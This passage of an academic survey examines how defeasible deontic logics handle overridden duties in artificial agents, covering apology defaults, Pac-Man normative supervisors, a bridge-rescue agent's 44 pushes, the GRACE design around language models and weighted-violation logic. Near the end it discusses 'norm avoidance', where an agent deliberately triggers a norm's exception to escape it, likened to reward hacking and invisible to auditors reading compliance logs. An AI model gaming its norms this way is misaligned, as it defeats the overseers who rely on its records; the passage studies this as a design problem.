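- *release*: L → Out(*promise*)

This default is binding, so *promise* is no longer triggered. The agent has no reason to go to lunch, not even a defeated one. But P is still true, because the agent did make a promise, and the rescue still entails "not M". *Apology* is therefore triggered as before, and the agent apologises for missing a lunch that the friend had cancelled. It would also apologise if there were no child and it had just stayed at home, because *apology* depends only on the promise and the absence, and the release changes neither.

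Adding the promise's status to the premise, so that *apology* leads from "P, not M, and not Out(*promise*)" to A, causes the opposite problem: the rescuer doesn't apologise in the ordinary rescue case. A default is triggered only if its premise follows from what the agent accepts. In this case, what the agent accepts entails neither Out(*promise*) nor its negation, so the revised default is never triggered.

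It works better to let the exclusion spread. The programmer adds this rule to the facts:

- If Out(*promise*), then Out(*apology*).

After a release, the agent derives Out(*promise*) and therefore Out(*apology*), so no duty to apologize follows. After an ordinary rescue, it derives neither, and the duty to apologize follows as before. The rule separates the two cases because excluding the promise also excludes the *apology* default, while overriding the promise does not.

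The table compares this solution with the simple default and with a reparation chain, assuming that releases and threats block the promise rule in the chain.

| Why the agent missed lunch | Does it owe an apology? | Reparation chain | *Apology* alone | *Apology* with shared exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It forgot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It rescued the child | Yes, according to Ross | No | Yes | Yes |
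| The friend released it | No | No | Yes | No |
| It had promised under threat | No | No | Yes | No |

A programmer could also redefine P as "the agent has a promise in force", so that a release makes P false. This is simpler if the agent always knows whether a promise is in force. If it must infer this from a garbled message or suspected threats, it needs defaults about the status of promises, and the programmer has to rank those defaults too.

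Sharing exclusions is cumbersome in practice because it requires a separate apology default and a separate rule for each duty. Under a general rule, the agent should make amends whenever it does not do what a triggered default supports. Horty's language already has names for defaults, but expressing this rule would also require a predicate such as Triggered(d) and a way to state what each default supports.

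A default leading from Triggered(d) to Out(d) would switch d off whenever d was triggered, and so remove the only reason for switching it off. If nothing else affected d, the theory would have no proper scenario. The programmer could prevent this by allowing Triggered only in rules about amends.

Even then, the general rule would produce too many apologies. Colin has a reason to support public education and a reason to send his son to a good private school. If he had made no promise to his wife and chose the private school because it mattered more, he would act against his triggered but defeated reason to support public education, yet there would be nobody to apologise to. The rule therefore also needs information about which defaults represent duties to someone, and to whom. Thomson's view that amends depend on whether the agent has violated a person's right suggests where to look for this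 information. The programmer would have to enter it, since neither the ranking nor the list of triggered defaults contains it.

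## What have artificial agents built on these logics done?

Most agents built on these logics have played games, delivered parcels in small simulated worlds or given advice about written cases, with about a dozen rules at most. In several tests, after a norm is overridden, the agent goes on as if it had never applied. No published test seems to involve an apology. The closest thing is a Pac-Man player that must stand still for one move after eating a ghost.

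### Advice on vaccination and a patient's refusal

Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, added oughts to a standard defeasible logic and implemented it in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their first test used Covid-19 guidance under which everyone ought to get vaccinated and wear a mask, with medical exemptions, and unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or to the pub. A defeater exempts key workers from the ban on going to work.

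The program's next cases were two unvaccinated women. Ms C is a key worker with a medical exemption from the vaccine, and Ms L is neither exempt nor a key worker. According to the program, Ms C ought to wear a mask and stay away from the pub, while Ms L ought to do both and also get vaccinated and stay away from work. Ms C's list doesn't show that the last two duties have lapsed for her, but it is still complete, because an exemption leaves no obligation behind.

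The second test is closer to a real conflict. Mrs A is 88, and her haemoglobin level has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months. She may have a bleeding stomach, which could kill her, but she refuses to be examined. The danger gives the doctor a duty to treat her, and her refusal would block that duty. But her anaemia casts doubt on her judgment, and that doubt cancels the refusal unless she has made a living will.

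The program gave these answers:

- If Mrs A has not refused, the doctor ought to obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin.
- If she has refused, the doctor ought to do the same four things.
- If she has refused and has a living will, there is nothing the doctor ought to do.

The program gives the same second answer whether or not the patient refused treatment, although a doctor who treats a patient against her stated wishes presumably owes her more explanation than one whose patient said nothing. The third answer has a similar fault, because once the living will prevails, the output is the same as for a patient who was never ill.

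Dennis and Perea del Olmo were more concerned about planning. Their program lists consent and examination as two separate duties, without specifying that consent comes first or that the examination depends on it. It also can't reason from ends to means. Given that a government ought to enable travel and that vaccine passports would do so, it does not infer a duty to introduce passports. They suggest that the logic should extend a duty to whatever would fulfil it. As stated, this is too broad, because if either of two measures would enable travel, the government would have to introduce both.

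### Pac-Man and the forbidden ghosts

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and obeying a norm may reduce that reward. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues added a "normative supervisor" to such an agent. According to Hatschka and colleagues, the supervisor encodes the norms and the current situation in defeasible deontic logic before each move. A theorem prover then checks which moves comply, and the agent chooses among those. If no move complies, it takes the least bad one.

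The test was a modified game of Pac-Man. Eating a large pellet frightens the two ghosts, and the player can then eat them for points. The "vegan" rules forbid eating either ghost, while the "vegetarian" rules forbid eating only the blue one.

Hatschka and colleagues built an alternative supervisor with answer set programming. Each norm is a constraint that the solver may break for a penalty. As with Delgrande's ranks and weights, breaking one constraint on a higher level is worse than breaking any number on lower levels, and penalties within a level add up.

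They trained a learner on 250 games, tested their supervisor on 1,000 games, and compared its results with those published for the earlier supervisor. They also tried a third set of rules, called "weak vegan", on their own system.

| Rules | Supervisor's logic | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Orange ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Defeasible deontic logic | 90.7% | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
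| Vegan | Answer set programming | 91.2% | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Defeasible deontic logic | 94.0% | 10 | 790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Answer set programming | 90.6% | 1 | 788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | Answer set programming | 89.9% | 2 | 43 | 6.7 s |

Both supervisors therefore work well. Some violations remain because the player can get trapped between two frightened ghosts, or reach a large pellet just as a ghost does. The newer supervisor's player won fewer vegetarian games, probably because it avoids eating the blue ghost even when that means losing.

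Of the rules in these tests, the weak vegan rules come closest to requiring amends. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. The first rule outranks the other two. Eating a ghost triggers the duty to stop even when the exception permits it, just as a missed lunch can trigger an apology default without any violation. Because the solver starts afresh at every move, the program has to save the fact that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost and add it to every later calculation.

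This system assigns a penalty when a norm is overridden, as when an agent misses dinner to take a child to hospital. If the programmer makes the dinner norm conditional on a promise, an agent that never promised incurs no penalty, so its total differs from that of an agent that broke a promise. But if several norms share a level and have equal weights, the total shows only the level at which a norm was overridden, not which norm it was. Rules also can't use a penalty as a condition, because the solver adds up the penalties after the rules have produced an outcome.

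A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), uses the supervisor during training as well as during play. Its simpler learning method could not handle the full Pac-Man game, so it uses a smaller version with one ghost. Pac-Man has a general duty of benevolence, and further rules state that eating a person is not benevolent and define what counts as eating. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes how Neufeld's later agents learn to earn rewards while giving priority to compliance. The environment labels each state the agent visits, the norms determine from these labels whether the agent has violated them, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

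### Learning a priority from a correction

Unlike the supervisors above, which start with a complete set of norms, the agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons* starts with none and learns its defaults from a moral judge, which may be a person or a program. The agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out, and if the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them off.

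At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It notes the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is drowning", and checks which of its duties conflict. Duties conflict if no single action would be a first step towards fulfilling all of them.
2. It finds the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random.
3. It rules out every action that would not begin to fulfil all the duties in that scenario, and chooses from the rest.
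4. If the judge objects, the judge names the duty the agent should have followed and the reason for it. The agent adds a default from the reason to the duty, unless it already has one, and ranks this default above every default in the scenario it had picked.

Suppose the agent has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but has not learned which matters more. Both situations arise at once, and it happens to wait. The judge objects that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent already has this default, so it only changes the ranking, and from then on it puts rescue first whenever the two duties conflict.

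People naturally criticise one another in this form, so the judge needs no training in logic. But in the last step, a single remark leads the agent to rank the rescue above everything it had relied on, including duties that never conflicted with it. If a second judge preferred waiting, the agent would add the opposite ranking, even though no default can rank both above and below another. The paper leaves inconsistent feedback to future work.

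### Forty-four people pushed off a bridge

Dargasz built such an agent in 2025 and tested it on a seven-by-seven grid. A reasoning unit applies Horty's definitions, and three neural networks carry out the results. One delivers the parcel, one rescues people, and one estimates whether a move would push somebody off the bridge, so that the agent can block that move. During 100 simulation runs, the agent learned from the judge, a program with fixed rules, that rescuing people outranks not pushing them.

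In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every parcel. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out a rescue in all of them. The two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and the agent pushed someone off the bridge each time.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that has a single network and receives rewards for delivering, for rescuing and for not pushing anyone. A published algorithm calculates how heavily to weight the moral rewards so that the behaviour with the highest total reward is also the best ethically. This agent also delivered every parcel. It rescued people in all 874 episodes in which someone was in the water, and pushed nobody. When someone blocked the bridge, it waited one step for them to move and still reached the swimmer in time. It had learned where people fell in and went there beforehand, which explains the larger number of rescues.

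The 44 pushes illustrate how an overridden duty can stop affecting what an agent does. The reason not to push was still in the theory, and an observer could see that it had been defeated, because Dargasz's display highlights the facts that hold and the duties that bind. But once the rescue prevailed, the rescue network took control, and nothing in it favored sparing the person on the bridge. A human rescuer who thought the swimmer mattered more would still wait a moment if the delay didn't endanger the swimmer. This is one sense in which a defeated duty can leave a residual obligation, namely to do what one still can for the person it protects.

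Dargasz defends the agent's priorities on the ground that the judge does not know how long a swimmer can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in. Rushing to the rescue is then reasonable. The defence is weaker when the odds are poor. In a further test, every episode began with the conflict, and a collision pushed the other person in half the time:

| Chance of drowning at each step | Pushes in 1,000 episodes | Episodes in which the rescue came in time |
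|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row because its ranking ignores probabilities. In the last row, it pushes more people into the water than it rescues. Dargasz concedes that people may object to the ranking because of such results, but does not settle how much the odds would have to change before the agent should rank the duties differently.

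After pushing someone in, the agent pulls that person out before going on to the original swimmer, because its rescue network has learned to start with whoever is closest. The network receives its reward only when nobody is left in the water. The judge's preferred order starts with the person who fell in first. The agent's order is a side effect of the reward, but an observer could easily mistake it for making amends out of a sense of responsibility.

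The record of conflicts can also miss violations. In another version there are two bridges, and somebody always stands on the left one. Dargasz trained the agent there, then moved the person to the right bridge without retraining the agent. The agent caused 438 pushes in 1,000 episodes but detected no conflicts, because the network that guards the bridge failed to detect the danger. An auditor who examined only the agent's reasoning would find no violations.

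The separate networks make such faults easier to repair. After Dargasz retrained the guarding network, the agent pushed nobody, but it delivered only 586 parcels because it kept trying to use the blocked bridge. It delivered all 1,000 after Dargasz also retrained the delivery network with the guard switched on. The single-network agent caused 195 pushes and made 477 deliveries after the same change, and it needed a new weight and complete retraining.

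Both agents put moral duties strictly before delivering the parcel. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to the person would have passed the delivery point. Both agents took the shortest route. Dargasz notes that delivering the parcel on the way would probably have been permissible, but neither design allows for it.

### Horty's defaults around a language model

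*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to almost any kind of agent, including language models. A moral module uses Horty's defaults to determine which kinds of action are permissible, the original agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks actions that don't comply. A moral advisor corrects the system much as the judge does in the bridge example.

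Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two defaults, one to protect sensitive data and a stronger one to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the assistant may not disclose it and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable. The module adds a reporting default and ranks it above data protection, the only other default the message triggered.

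The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting outranks data protection, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The module therefore permits the assistant either to report or to respect those wishes, and the language model decides. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model can estimate how serious the danger is. But it also leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the component that the rest of the system is supposed to control.

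The duty to protect data stays defeated whichever option the model chooses. If the model reports the danger, nothing on the list of permissible actions requires it to disclose only what the emergency services need. If it respects the patient's wishes instead, nothing it does conflicts with protecting the patient's location, yet that duty is still missing from the list. This is because the reporting default remains triggered and continues to defeat data protection, even though the model reports nothing.

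The same fault released an agent from a lunch obligation because of a lift it could not give, and Horty's revised definition of defeat avoids the fault in both cases. Under that definition, an assistant that follows the patient's wishes can't add the reporting default to its scenario without dropping those wishes, which are not ranked below that default. Reporting therefore no longer defeats data protection, and the assistant has to keep the location confidential.

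Jahn and colleagues report no test results for the complete system. They mention two proof-of-concept programs by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably agents follow it, and how well the system learns from real human overseers.

Researchers have also used deontic logics to check what a language model writes. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) discusses a medical case with one reason to give a treatment and one against it, where a further fact removes the conflict by undercutting one of the reasons. One of the logics can express both reasons as conditional norms but is not designed for undercutting. The language model instead rewrote its explanation to state that, given the further fact, the reason for the treatment takes precedence. The logic then derived a duty to give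 the treatment.

The conclusion is correct, and both reasons remain among the premises. But the rewriting turned an exclusion into an override, so anyone reading the formal version would think the reason against the treatment had been outweighed, and might conclude that the doctor still owed the patient something because of it. The language model also supplied the priority, so the logic could check only whether the conclusion followed from that priority.

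### Choosing the least bad violation

An agent can also keep all its norms and look for the least serious combination of violations, instead of removing the weaker norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz took this approach in 2018 for uncertain settings, weighing the violations that build up over time. Such an agent can recognize that waiting one step at the bridge adds very little to the total violation, which a fixed ranking of two duties does not show.

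*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) combines weighted violations with a logic of obligation and belief ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In this logic, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Explosion does not follow, because obligations apply only to single acts and do not extend to their consequences. This restriction also means that, like defeasible deontic logic, the logic cannot express Smith's duty to fight or serve.

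In one example, an emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass, a norm with weight 1. There is a cyclist on the right, so the car also ought not to move right, a norm with weight 2. The car stays put because this violates the norm with the lower weight. It is still true that the car ought to move right, and the car has violated that norm.

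Engesser and Ciabattoni don't discuss apologies, but their language can express the rule that the rescuer at the pond needs, because a norm's condition can mention an obligation. Suppose that the rescue has weight 10 and the lunch promise has weight 1. A third norm, also with weight 1, requires the agent to apologise if it ought to meet the friend and does not. The agent can't both rescue the child and go to lunch, so its main options cost:

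| The agent ... | Norms violated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| rescues the child and apologises | promise | 1 |
| rescues the child and doesn't apologise | promise, apology | 2 |
| goes to lunch | rescue | 10 |

The best decision is to rescue the child and apologise. If the friend has cancelled, or obtained the promise by threats, a suitable condition on the promise norm stops it from applying. The designer can then list the duty to go to lunch as not in force, and no apology is due. One apology norm therefore covers forgetting, rescues, releases and threats, which a reparation chain could not do.

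As with any weights that add up, enough lunch promises would outweigh the child. The levels in answer set programming avoid this problem.

An agent's beliefs can also keep it from making the best decision. If the car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist, it assumes there is one and does not move, even though moving right would violate no norm if the lane were clear. Engesser and Ciabattoni show that the decision the agent considers best is in fact the best one if its beliefs are accurate and every norm depends on what it believes. They therefore rewrite the first norm as "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and the second as "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist".

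The uncertain car still stays put, but it no longer violates a norm, because the rewriting has moved the exception into the norm's condition and the duty to make way no longer applies. If the car holds up an ambulance because of a cyclist who was never there, its record will not show a violation. A designer who wants both accurate decisions and a useful record would have to keep the original norm as well, at least for record-keeping.

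When norms depend on beliefs in this way, a program can quickly translate the problem into one that existing optimisation software can handle. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not implemented the translation yet, so there are no results on how well it would work with many norms.

Here is how an overridden norm fares in the systems that have been worked out in most detail:

| Question | Dennis and Perea del Olmo | Hatschka and colleagues | Dargasz | Engesser and Ciabattoni (not yet implemented) |
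|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the theory? | Yes, as a rule | Yes, as a constraint | Yes, as a default | Yes, as a norm |
| Marked as applying today? | Only as an applicable rule that loses | Yes, by a cost | Yes, as triggered but defeated | Yes, as a violated obligation |
| Derivable as a pro tanto duty? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Able to change what comes next? | No | Only through a rule about the act itself | No | With an added norm |

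### Where the norms and their ranking come from

People wrote the norms for most of these systems by hand, and even simple norms took a lot of work. To forbid eating a ghost, Hatschka and colleagues had to describe every relative position from which a move might lead to eating one. A duty such as "see to it that the child stays dry" would be harder still, because the agent must also prevent other things from getting the child wet.

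Language models may take over some of this work. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses them to turn legal texts into rules with obligations, prohibitions, permissions and a ranking. Laws at least state their norms explicitly. Alcaraz points out that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that reinstate it, may be even harder than writing down the norm. Alcaraz's thesis therefore includes an algorithm that extracts such reasons automatically.

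The agent in Alcaraz's thesis, π-NoCCHIO, also has advisors who represent different stakeholders and construct arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The agent learns from the resulting judgments, and Alcaraz evaluated it in simulated taxi environments.

Rankings are harder to obtain than norms. Answer set programming gives each obligation a level and a weight, which makes every pair comparable, so the programmer cannot leave the obligations of Sartre's student unranked. Dargasz's agent learned its ranking from a judge with a hard-coded theory, so it only recovered what its designer had already decided. The experiment shows that the learning method works with a consistent judge, but not what the agent would learn from a group of people who disagree. Jahn and colleagues suggest that an expert committee could serve as the judge.

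Learning creates a further problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent that knows what suspends a norm may bring that situation about to escape the norm, like someone who leaves the coffee machine on to get out of a birthday party. Alcaraz proposes ways to prevent this and compares it with reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. An auditor could not detect norm avoidance from a log of final obligations, because the agent complies with every norm still in force. The auditor would also need to know which norm was suspended and whether the agent had caused the exception.
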